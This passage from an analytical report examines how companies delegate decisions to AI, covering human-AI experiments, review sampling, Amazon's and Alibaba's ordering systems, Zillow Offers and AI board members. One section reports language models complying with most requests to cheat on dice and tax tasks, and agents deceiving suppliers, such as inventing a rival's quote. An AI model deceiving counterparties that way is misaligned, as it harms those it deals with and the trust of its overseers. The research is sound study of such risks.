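If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would score 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. The bird-watchers came close, but the review readers fell nearly 20 points short because they could not tell when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to defer. Companies most want a human check on tasks where they doubt their system, but the check is least worthwhile where people do hardly better than chance.

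Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a set of options, as investment committees usually do. They gained 0.19 in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, although that gain could be due to chance. In over 95 percent of cases, the person received the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the job from the start. Their results were better on average, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

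Later work has mostly confirmed this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers a more recent and almost entirely different set of experiments. It again finds that AI helps people, but that the combination does not beat whichever of the two does better alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work. In the food group, the system could forecast sales of existing products while a manager judges whether a supermarket will keep its promise to stock the new ones. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss in the original analysis disappears if it includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

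The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the original analysis and found only ten in which any participants were told whether their answers had been correct. When people received both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. Explanations seem to help people when they can check them against results, and to mislead them otherwise. But the 0.30 estimate rests on 24 results and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

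If Berger and colleagues are right, human checks should work better for pricing than for acquisitions, because managers who overrule the system on a price soon see the results.

### Executives and entrepreneurs who ask a chatbot

Most of these experiments used systems that give one answer to one narrow question. With a chatbot, the user can ask about any topic and choose which parts of the answer to use.

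In 2025 Harvard Business Review published an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and forecast what it would be in a month. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers and others consulted ChatGPT, before everyone had a chance to revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to peers.

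Everyone forecast the same share, so the result depends heavily on how Nvidia's price moved. If it had soared, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate. Hundreds of forecasts for one company are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over many companies. Still, separate research on the models suggests that the optimism was not due to chance. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expect recent trends in a share to continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too high on average, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who adopts such a range will be more confident than he should be. A group of colleagues is more likely to include somebody who thinks the price has already risen too far.

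*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of them, chosen at random, access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant lowered performance by nearly 10 percent among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly at the start. It may have raised performance by over 15 percent among those who had been doing well, though this estimate is less certain.

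The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but apparently differed in which advice they carried out. A chatbot can tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices and advertise more, which sounds sensible, but he needs to know whether his margins are large enough. This fits the bird and hotel-review results, where people gained from AI if they were good at the task themselves. So AI advice may harm the division managers who most need help. A company that gives every manager an assistant and looks only at the average could see no effect, even as its stronger divisions improve and its weaker ones decline.

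### What people ask of a machine that they would not do themselves

Managers also set a system's goals, and the form of that instruction can affect how honestly they behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Online participants in the United States saw ten rolls and reported them, earning one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

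Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others handed the reporting to a simple program and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, choose example data for the program to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same:

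| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95 percent |
| A program with a written rule for each number | about 75 percent |
| A program trained on chosen examples | about 50 percent |
| A program with a profit dial | about 15 percent |

To cheat with written rules, a person has to spell out the lie, for example "if the roll is one, report six". With the dial, he only has to ask for profit, and the program generates the false report. Köbis and colleagues counted every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some people who turned it one notch may not have thought of it that way. But the drop in honesty from 95 to 15 percent is too large for that to explain all of it.

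In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for language models. They did not ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models complied more often. Across the dice task and a second task about declaring income for tax, human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task.

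The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, but the vending-machine agents that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 still deceived suppliers when only the final bank balance counted. A profit target in a company works much like the dial. If a division head tells an AI purchasing agent to cut costs by 10 percent, it may invent a rival's quote without being asked, and he may sincerely believe he would never ask for one. A human buyer given the same target might refuse to lie, or at least ask him about it first. A company that replaces her with an agent loses that possible objection, which it probably never counted as a safeguard.

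Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was a flat ban on the specific misconduct, placed at the end of the user's instructions. For the purchasing agent, this might be "never cite an offer that no supplier has made". Such bans belong in the mandate next to the spending limits, but a company can ban only the misconduct it anticipates. It should also record who set the target and what the instructions said, so that a manager cannot later blame the deception on the system alone.

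### The arithmetic of review

If the food group's ordering system makes 4,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one properly, checking them all would take 333 hours, the full working day of about 42 people. Four reviewers would have less than 30 seconds for each decision, but the company could still report that a human approves every order.

Even 42 careful reviewers might do harm. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. If the reviewers correct half of these but also wrongly change 1 percent of the 3,960 good decisions, they fix 20 errors and create about 40 new ones. The company ends the day with about 60 bad decisions instead of 40. To break even at that catch rate, the reviewers must wrongly change no more than about one good decision in 200. This gets harder as the system improves, because good decisions outnumber bad ones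 by more.

Most companies will therefore check only some of the decisions. A random 2 percent sample of a day's decisions contains 80, which one person can review in just under seven hours. On average it includes 0.8 of the 40 errors, and on 44 percent of days it includes none. Checking the sample therefore prevents almost no errors, but it does measure the error rate. Over 20 working days the reviewer checks 1,600 decisions and should find about 16 errors. If the true rate doubles, the count rises to about 32, a change too large to attribute to chance.

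The same reviewer could instead check the 80 largest orders. Suppose the system spends $4 million a day, half of it on those 80 orders at $25,000 each, and a mistake wastes 10 percent of an order's value. The reviewer still finds only 0.8 errors a day on average, but correcting them saves $2,000, compared with $80 for a random sample. However, nobody checks the small orders. If the system starts to overpay by $20 on each of the other 3,920, the company loses $78,400 a day through an error that a random sample would reveal on the first morning.

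Review by exception sends a person the cases that look unusual, either because the system reports low confidence or because the order breaks a rule, for example with a price 20 percent above the last one. If there are 40 errors and the 80 decisions sent for review include 60 percent of them, the reviewer sees 24 errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Decisions | Errors among them | What gets through |
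|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 40 | Whatever 42 tired people miss |
| A random sample | 80 | 0.8 | Almost every individual error |
| The largest orders | 80 | 0.8, all costly | Small errors that repeat |
| Exceptions | 80 | 24, if the flags work | Errors that look normal |

The 60 percent is an assumption, and the method depends on accurate flags. A system that has the wrong energy price will assign high confidence to wrong decisions on every order that depends on that price, and it will flag none of them. The narrow ranges that Chen and colleagues found in language models' forecasts are another reason not to rely on a model's own confidence. Rules that the company writes separately, using data that the system does not control, are safer.

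The three partial methods miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. A reviewer with time for 80 checks might take the 30 largest orders, 30 exceptions and 20 drawn at random from the rest. Only the random checks can reveal errors that the company did not know to look for, but they seem wasteful on most days, and a manager under pressure will want to cut them first.

These methods only work if reviewers pay attention, and a low number of overrides could mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. The company can check by planting a few wrong orders among the 80 and blocking them from reaching a supplier. If the reviewer approves four of five planted errors, the company should assume that real ones are getting through at a similar rate. It could test an investment committee the same way, with an occasional proposal whose forecast contains a known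 mistake, but the committee sees only 20 proposals a year, so its members would soon learn to expect this.

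## Pricing, ordering and purchasing systems already in use

A reviewer who checks orders one at a time can miss their cumulative effect. Suppose the food group's ordering system cuts its order for a frozen lasagne by 2 percent every week. No single cut looks wrong, but after a year the order is 35 percent of its original size (0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35), and the company has largely abandoned the product without anyone deciding to drop it. Small changes in prices and purchases accumulate in the same way, and companies have used automated pricing, ordering and purchasing systems long enough to leave some record of the results.

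### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's goods to buy, which warehouses to put them in and what to pay. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how software took over this work. In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether the work needed people at all. A machine-learning team under Ralf Herbrich first tried textbook methods, which worked on perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products but failed on those that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula on the previous year's orders and compared the results with what the managers had done.

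| Period | What the software did | What a vendor manager could do |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Ran in tests on past orders | Order by hand |
| The next few years | Showed forecasts in the ordering tools | Use the forecasts or ignore them |
| From 2015 | Placed orders by default | Override it, with increasing difficulty |
| From about 2016 | Judged suppliers' offers for short sales through a web portal | Much less, since suppliers no longer had to call |

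Amazon named the programme "Hands off the Wheel" in 2015, and senior managers set targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave to the software. According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, managers could at first override the software easily, for example to raise an order when a brand had told them about an advertising campaign that the forecast did not include. Later they could still override it, but they had to spend time justifying each change, and some changes needed approval from the head of the category. Overrides also counted against the targets.

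Herbrich says in TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* that Amazon's vendor managers went from ordering goods to finding faults in the data. In one case, the system kept getting its forecasts for white socks wrong, and a review found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours. One former employee recalled a category whose staff fell from 12 to three in two years. Many of the displaced workers became product or program managers, who develop new services.

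Two undated job advertisements suggest that Amazon did not hand all of this work over to software. In one, Amazon sought an engineer for a system that would make the final decisions in negotiations with tens of thousands of suppliers. In the other, it sought someone to lead a team of vendor managers, forecast the category's growth and handle "strategic vendor negotiations". Amazon seems to have automated most routine dealings and kept people to deal with the most important suppliers.

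Most praise for the results comes from people who worked on the programme or alongside it. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) provides better evidence, reporting randomised trials on thousands of products at a large online retailer. The paper does not name the retailer, but one of its trials also appears in a 2022 paper that *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites as an account of Amazon's system.

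The first version of the program cut stock by 15.2 percent with no clear change in "reward", the financial measure it was trained to maximise. A later version raised reward by 3.5 percent in one trial and 2.7 percent in another. In those trials, sales rose by 3.4 and 1.8 percent respectively, and Amazon held 11.1 and 3.3 percent more stock. In a backtest, the same type of program had beaten a simple ordering rule by 17.8 percent. The gains in the live trials were smaller partly because the program was compared with Amazon's existing ordering software, a stronger baseline. Since that software was also automated, the trials do not measure how much Amazon gained by taking the orders away from its managers.

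### Alibaba's ordering system

*DeepStock*, a paper on a recent system at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that by October 2025 the software ordered all the goods that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping site. The system covered over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Three of the paper's seven authors work for Alibaba.

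The program learns by trying ordering rules in a simulation built from past sales and adjusting them to improve a score. The score combines the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time a unit spends in the warehouse. In the version that Xie and colleagues tested on past data, cutting the out-of-stock share by one percentage point improved the score about as much as cutting warehouse time by two days. People at Alibaba choose this weighting, and a small change to it can alter the stock of every product at once. Managers who no longer place orders can still have a great deal of influence through settings like this.

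Alibaba also built an old idea from inventory theory into the program:

order = target stock − stock on hand and on its way, or zero if that is negative

If the target is 500 units and 320 are already on hand or on their way, the program orders 180. This makes the order easy to check, though a neural network with up to billions of parameters still sets the target. In similar work, Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) add known features of good ordering rules to a network in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. They argue that this can make the network easier to interpret and more robust.

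Alibaba's gains from the system shrank as the company used it for more products. In July 2024 Alibaba tried it on 10 percent of its imported products, and their time in stock fell by 9.5 days compared with the other 90 percent. But the team had picked products with serious stock problems, which had the most room to improve and might have recovered somewhat anyway. In April 2025 Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87 percent of domestic ones. It then compared the results with a simulation of what the old programs would have ordered that month. Time in stock was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out.

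Alibaba estimates that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7 percent, and saves 13.3 million yuan (just under $2 million) a year in financing costs. The saving does not account for the cost of building and running the system, which Xie and colleagues do not give. Time in stock also fell by 20 percent between the summers of 2024 and 2025, but many other things could have changed in a year.

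A company that tested the system only on its worst products could have advertised a gain five to ten times too large. Companies also have little reason to publish a paper about an ordering program they tried and removed. Reports like Alibaba's are good evidence that such a system can run for months on a very large range of goods, but they don't reliably indicate how much another company should expect to gain. Alibaba now uses the system for everything, so it has no products left under the old method for comparison.

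### Zillow Offers

A large failure is harder for a listed company to hide. Zillow, an American property website, publishes the "Zestimate", a computer estimate of the value of more than 100 million homes. In April 2018 it also began buying, renovating and reselling homes under the name Zillow Offers. Many details of what went wrong come from a lawsuit by investors. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their complaint, which Zillow disputes and no trial has tested.

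An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. Zillow then sent a pricing expert to adjust the estimate, and computer models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without an expert adjusting it first.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024, partly because a larger business would have lower costs per home. In early 2021 Zillow fell behind because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low. In June it upgraded the Zestimate to react faster to the market. According to the complaint, it had also begun "Project Ketchup", under which managers added an "overlay" to the price the algorithm and analysts had set. The overlays averaged between 4 and 8 percent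 in the summer of 2021. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), a later order from the same court, puts them at up to 7 percent and says purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

Zillow aimed for a result within 2 percent of break-even on each home. On a $400,000 home, that is $8,000 either way. A managers' overlay of 4 to 8 percent adds $16,000 to $32,000 to the offer. Errors are also more expensive because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose three homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values them at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. Each owner will take any offer above $395,000. Zillow buys two homes and overpays by $20,000 in total, even though the model is right on average. If managers add 5 percent to every offer, the offers become $399,000, $420,000 and $441,000. All three owners accept, and Zillow's total overpayment triples to $60,000.

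Zillow allegedly cut back on renovations and paid contractors less for them to save money. Contractors began to refuse the work, and unfinished homes piled up. Each month of delay added interest and forced Zillow to rely on a longer-range forecast.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 18 October it stopped making new purchases for the rest of the year. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. The business that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter, and the company expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

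Barton blamed the forecasts, saying their error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). On the earnings call, Zillow Group said it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. Two weeks earlier, it had blamed the pause in buying on shortages of labour and supplies.

The market did change quickly. Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021) show that the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range was 48 percent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3 percent. The slowdown was bad for a company that had just added more than 6,600 unsold homes to its stock.

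The investors blame management, and the size of the write-down is consistent with their account. If all $304 million related to the 9,680 homes bought that quarter, the loss was about $31,400 a home, or 8 percent of a $400,000 price, which is at the top of the range of the alleged overlays. This is weak evidence, because the overlays reportedly lasted only until August, and where the model had underestimated a home's value, an overlay may just have corrected the error. Zillow could settle the question by comparing the algorithm's price, the purchase price and the resale price of each home, but it has not published those figures.

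The overlays' existence seems less doubtful than their effect. Zillow argued that it first revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021, according to a court of appeals opinion included in its petition to the Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026). This argument concerns only the date of disclosure. The trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

Management decided how many homes to expose to the error, whatever share of it came from the model. The same average overpayment on 1,000 homes would have cost about $31 million. Zillow's managers could always overrule the software, and if the investors are right, their overrides made thousands of purchases worse at once. A limit on the number of homes waiting for renovation would have stopped the buying early, whether the fault lay in the forecasts or the overlays.

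### Empty shelves and the next budget

Published estimates can also distort the data used to produce later estimates. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) uses a mathematical model and Zillow sales data to argue that sellers rely too heavily on such estimates. Sale prices then move towards the estimates, so an algorithm that learns from those sales looks more accurate than it is. The paper does not measure whether this contributed to the losses at Zillow Offers.

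Airlines hold some seats for business travellers who book late and pay a high fare, and they use past high-fare sales to decide how many. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows what happens if an airline ignores the fact that some of these travellers will buy a cheap ticket when they can. High-fare sales fall, so the airline holds fewer seats next time and sells more cheap tickets. High-fare sales then fall again, and revenue declines with each round.

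An ordering system can do the same to a product by leaving shelves empty. Suppose shoppers want 80 packs of the frozen lasagne in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half, an average of 100. The system starts every week with as many packs as it forecasts. Its next forecast is the average of recorded sales, which leave out shoppers who found the shelf empty.

The proposal for the $10 million production line, which had an NPV of $1.37 million at $3 million of cash a year, also uses the next forecast. For simplicity, this example assumes that the cash falls in proportion to the sales forecast.

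| Round | Packs stocked | Sold in a slow week | Sold in a busy week | Next forecast | NPV of the production line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | $0.24 million |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | −$0.33 million |
| 3 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | −$0.62 million |

Demand never changed, but after the second round the committee has a sound financial reason to reject the product line. It has full authority over the decision, and its arithmetic is correct. If it then cuts the product's advertising as well, real demand may fall, which would make the decision look right in the figures.

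Most retailers stock more than the average forecast, a safeguard the example leaves out. With 120 packs on the shelf each week, the store would sell 100 on average and the forecast would stay correct. A retailer can also estimate the sales it missed. If 100 packs sell at an even pace and run out after five days and 20 hours, the system can calculate that 120 would have sold in a full week. Alibaba makes this kind of estimate from the time a product ran out. This method works badly for goods that sell out in the first hour, and it can't be used for a product the store has stopped carrying.

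The airline result does not depend on automation, and people using spreadsheets can cause the same decline. Software repeats the mistake faster and across more products, though it can also apply the correction to all of them. The work by Cooper and colleagues is mathematical, and there is little evidence on how often real companies lose products or investments this way. The affected products look like ordinary failures, so a company would have to search for them, for instance by fully restocking a few declining products for two months.

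### Losing the ability to go back

Amazon's leaders chose to move decisions to software, but a company can also lose control without choosing to, as the people who know how to do the work another way leave. Suppose the food group automates its orders, keeps its 12 buyers as reviewers, and replaces those who leave with people who have never placed an order by hand. If a fifth of the buyers leave each year, about four of the original 12 remain after five years. Staff stop updating the old spreadsheet because nobody opens it, and the notes on which suppliers deliver late go out of date. Each step saves a little money, and nobody ever formally decides to give up manual ordering.

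The best direct evidence comes from accounting. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm that used software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software seemed to work well until managers discontinued it. According to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024), the accountants then struggled to do the work by hand, which disrupted service to clients.

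*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the case, describes how the loss of skill reinforced itself. As staff relied on the software more, they paid less attention to it, practised less, and checked its results less carefully, which made them rely on it even more. Workers and managers may not notice this while the software is running. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency in his team. He may be right about the benefit, since years of faster work could outweigh one difficult changeover.

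This is good evidence that a company can lose a skill without noticing, but it comes from one firm and one program, so it does not show how common the problem is. Placing orders may also be easier to relearn than accounting rules. The reports on Amazon show that staff left their old jobs and learned to diagnose the system's data. Nobody has reported Amazon trying to return to manual ordering, so it is unknown whether it could.

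Older software is easier to preserve than human skill. Alibaba could still simulate its old ordering programs after it replaced them, because it had the code. A buyer's methods are mostly in her head, and the company keeps them only if somebody still uses them. The food group could ask staff to order a random 1 percent of its products by hand each month. If they earned 5 percent less on those products than the system would have, the practice would cost 0.05 percent of the profit on the whole range. The company could also compare the system's results with those of the hand-ordered products.

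## AI on boards and investment committees: cases and surveys

Some boards and investment committees now use AI systems for large decisions too, such as buying a company or funding a new plant. These cases are harder to assess than Amazon's or Alibaba's because a board makes a few dozen decisions a year and keeps its discussions private, and most of what outsiders know comes from the organisation that installed the system.

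### Samruk-Kazyna and its digital director

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is more like a very large holding company than a fund that buys shares. It owns the national railway and the postal service and has majority stakes in the oil company KazMunayGas and in Kazatomprom, the world's largest uranium producer. According to Origo's *Letartóztatták két óriásvállalat vezetőjét* (2026), its companies had revenue of about $36 billion in 2025 and more than 254,000 employees. The government is the sole shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

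Many of the board's powers concern the portfolio. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a lawyer's analysis for investors, Ospanov (2025) lists purchases and sales of stakes of 10 percent or more in other companies, very large transfers of assets, and borrowing that increases the fund's liabilities by 10 percent or more of its equity.

An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of the Samruk-Kazyna fund on 26 September 2025. The fund announced the appointment on 2 October in *First in the Region* (2025), describing SKAI as a digital independent director with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

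The fund says that SKAI analyses the board's decisions since 2008, along with regulations and other documents. Engineers may have trained the model on those decisions, or the system may only look them up. A system that looks them up can show directors a precedent they have forgotten, while a model trained to reproduce them would mostly learn to match the board's choices. Either way, the system would also need data on results to identify which decisions turned out well.

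The fund's record of results may have gaps. In December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev cited the state auditor's finding that the fund had removed targets it missed from its development plan, according to Ak Zhaiyk's *Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону* (2026). If SKAI has only the revised plans, it cannot learn from those failures.

### What the votes reveal

BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* reports on a government briefing in January 2026 at which Samruk-Kazyna's managing director for digitalisation described SKAI's work. By then SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each, or between 18 and 42 votes in total. It produces a conclusion on each item and votes accordingly. It had voted for almost every item, as had the other board members.

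Managers usually remove weak proposals before boards see them, so near-unanimous approval is normal. SKAI's votes are therefore almost useless as evidence, because a program that always voted "for" would have much the same record.

SKAI's votes can't have changed much either. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, seven people and SKAI. Under simple majority voting, SKAI's vote affects the result only if the people split four to three.

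SKAI may still influence the board, even on unanimous decisions, if directors read its conclusions before making up their minds. The fund could test this by having directors write down their votes before reading the conclusions and counting how many change them afterwards. It could also compare SKAI's past conclusions with what happened. Vedomosti's *Почему в Казахстане задержали руководителей суверенного фонда и железной дороги* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov complained to the board on 4 November 2026 that some investment projects had missed their deadlines. If any of those projects had come before the board since SKAI joined, a warning in its conclusions would be evidence in the system's favour.

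The claim that SKAI is independent is weak. The fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that the shareholder had elected SKAI as an independent director, as Ospanov notes, but the fund's own list of directors shows only four people as independent and SKAI as a member. BAQ.KZ reports that Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the language model behind SKAI's vote. The prime minister chairs the board, and the fund's staff look after the system. A human director with such ties to the owner and the management would have trouble qualifying as independent.

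### The regulator's answer and the pilot

Kazakhstan's association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether the AI's appointment was lawful. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reports the reply, which the association published in January. The regulator said that under the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may be a director. It added that the rule applies to all such companies, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and bears personal responsibility.

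The fund had relied on a special law that governs it, under which the shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, writing before the regulator's answer appeared, argued that this law specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible, so the general rule still applies. On the fund's reading, the government might also be able to elect another company as a director.

Ospanov also notes that when the board votes by ballot without meeting, somebody has to sign for SKAI, although the law forbids directors to delegate their duties. Somebody also uploads the documents and sets up the system for each meeting. That person could influence the vote by leaving out an unfavourable report, and the minutes would still attribute the vote to SKAI.

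Only the shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can ask a court to overturn it. A lawsuit seems unlikely because the fund's only shareholder appointed SKAI and the directors nearly always agree. Ospanov still advises investors who make deals with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. SKAI's vote therefore creates some legal risk for the fund, although it has probably never decided an outcome.

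The fund kept SKAI after the regulator's answer. Its railway company prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2026, and *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of the draft listing document, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Investors can sue over a misleading share offer, so this wording deserves more weight than a press release, even in a draft. But SKAI still counts as part of the board, so calling it a pilot member does not obviously satisfy a rule that all members must be human.

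On 11 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, as Trend's *Kazakhstan detains heads of Samruk-Kazyna and KTZ over corruption suspicions* (2026) reports. Three days later a court ordered his pretrial detention. The authorities had not published details of the alleged crimes, and no court had convicted him.

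The government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, in his place on 1 December. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Tokayev criticised ineffective boards and duplicated management jobs that day and gave the government a month to draft reforms. He also wanted the fund's companies to lead in adopting advanced technologies, and the country to develop its own AI. It is unclear whether SKAI will keep its seat.

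These events provide little evidence about whether SKAI works. In November 2025, less than two months after SKAI joined, the state auditor had criticised weak control over the development plan and poorly performing investments, so the faults are older than the system. The events do show how much a director depends on what managers choose to report, and software that works from the same board papers has the same weakness.

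### A target of 70 percent

SKAI's board seat attracted most of the attention, but the fund has larger plans for AI below board level. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes AI assistants for seven areas, including procurement, finance and investments, and the fund's plan to merge them into a single assistant. Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ* reports Zhakupov's goal of having AI take part in 70 percent of management decisions within two years.

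"Take part" could mean that a manager reads a summary before deciding, or that a system places the order and informs him later. These are the first and last of the five degrees of delegation, and both count equally toward the target. The easiest way for a manager to reach 70 percent is to run routine papers through the assistant.

The fund also expects AI to bring in more than $1.3 billion over five years, or about $260 million a year. That is a plausible amount, roughly 0.7 percent of its companies' 2025 revenue. About half of the expected gain would come from one KazMunayGas project that recommends how to maintain pressure in oil reservoirs. Most of the gain would therefore come from running existing businesses better, and very little from choosing between them.

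Each portfolio company must also use AI to raise its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by 5 percent in 2026. An oil company's profit can rise by more than that just because the oil price rises. Managers with this target have good reason to credit AI with any improvement, and the fund can check their claims only if it measured what the same operations earned without AI.

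### Advisers without a vote

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that manages about $370 billion, uses a system called MAIA in its main investment committee. In The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests*, deputy chief executive Waleed Al Muhairi calls it an AI member of the committee but does not mention it having a vote. MAIA summarises proposals, checks valuations and presents the case against investing.

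A system that argues against every deal can give the committee an objection that an ambitious employee might keep to himself. But because the system always objects, its objection is no sign that a deal is bad. The committee learns something only from the reasons, and it has to judge which of them are serious.

Al Muhairi says MAIA has "more than earned her keep" and also makes mistakes, but he gives no figures. Suppose a committee receives 20 proposals, of which 14 would each earn $5 million and six would each lose $10 million. Funding all 20 would earn $10 million. If MAIA persuades the committee to drop three bad proposals and two good ones, the total rises to $30 million. If the committee instead drops three bad proposals and six good ones, the total stays at $10 million.

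In both cases executives could truthfully name three losses that the system had helped them avoid, but the good deals they rejected would not appear in the accounts. Deep Knowledge Ventures had the same difficulty in showing what VITAL was worth. Mubadala could make a better case by having MAIA estimate the probability of loss for every proposal, including those the committee rejects, and publishing how those estimates compare with later results where it can observe them.

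Lloyds Banking Group uses AI in a more limited way. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a report in The Times that Lloyds in April became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and reduce human bias. Planning agendas can affect decisions, because a proposal that comes last on a crowded agenda gets less discussion.

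International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi investment group, has an AI observer named Aiden Insight on its board. According to Ospanov, it follows the discussion live and offers data and proposals.

| System | What it gives the directors | Degree of delegation | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI | A conclusion on each item, plus one vote of eight | Recommends | Official statements, a regulator's reply and a draft listing document |
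| MAIA | Valuation checks and the case against a deal | Informs and recommends | An executive's interview |
| Lloyds' tool | Help with agendas and analysis | Informs | A newspaper report |
| Aiden Insight | Analysis and suggestions during meetings | Informs and recommends | The company's announcement |

SKAI casts a vote, but a purchase still needs a majority of the board. None of the four systems can move money unless people act. Public evidence shows that the systems exist and roughly what they are for, but not how many decisions changed because of them or how results compare with and without them.

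### An investment process run by 44 agents

The boards above added a system to an existing committee. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, instead hand almost all the analysis to AI agents and leave people to set the limits and approve the result. The three are co-founders of Altbridge, a New York company, so this is a design by its developers and not an outside assessment. The agents divide money among 18 classes of shares, bonds and other assets, all available through exchange-traded funds. They work in six stages:

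1. One agent classifies the economy as expanding, late in the cycle, in recession or recovering.
2. An agent for each asset class estimates its return and risk and writes a memo.
3. Another agent estimates how the asset classes move together.
4. Twenty-one agents each build a portfolio by a different method.
5. These agents review and vote on one another's portfolios, and the five with the best scores revise theirs.
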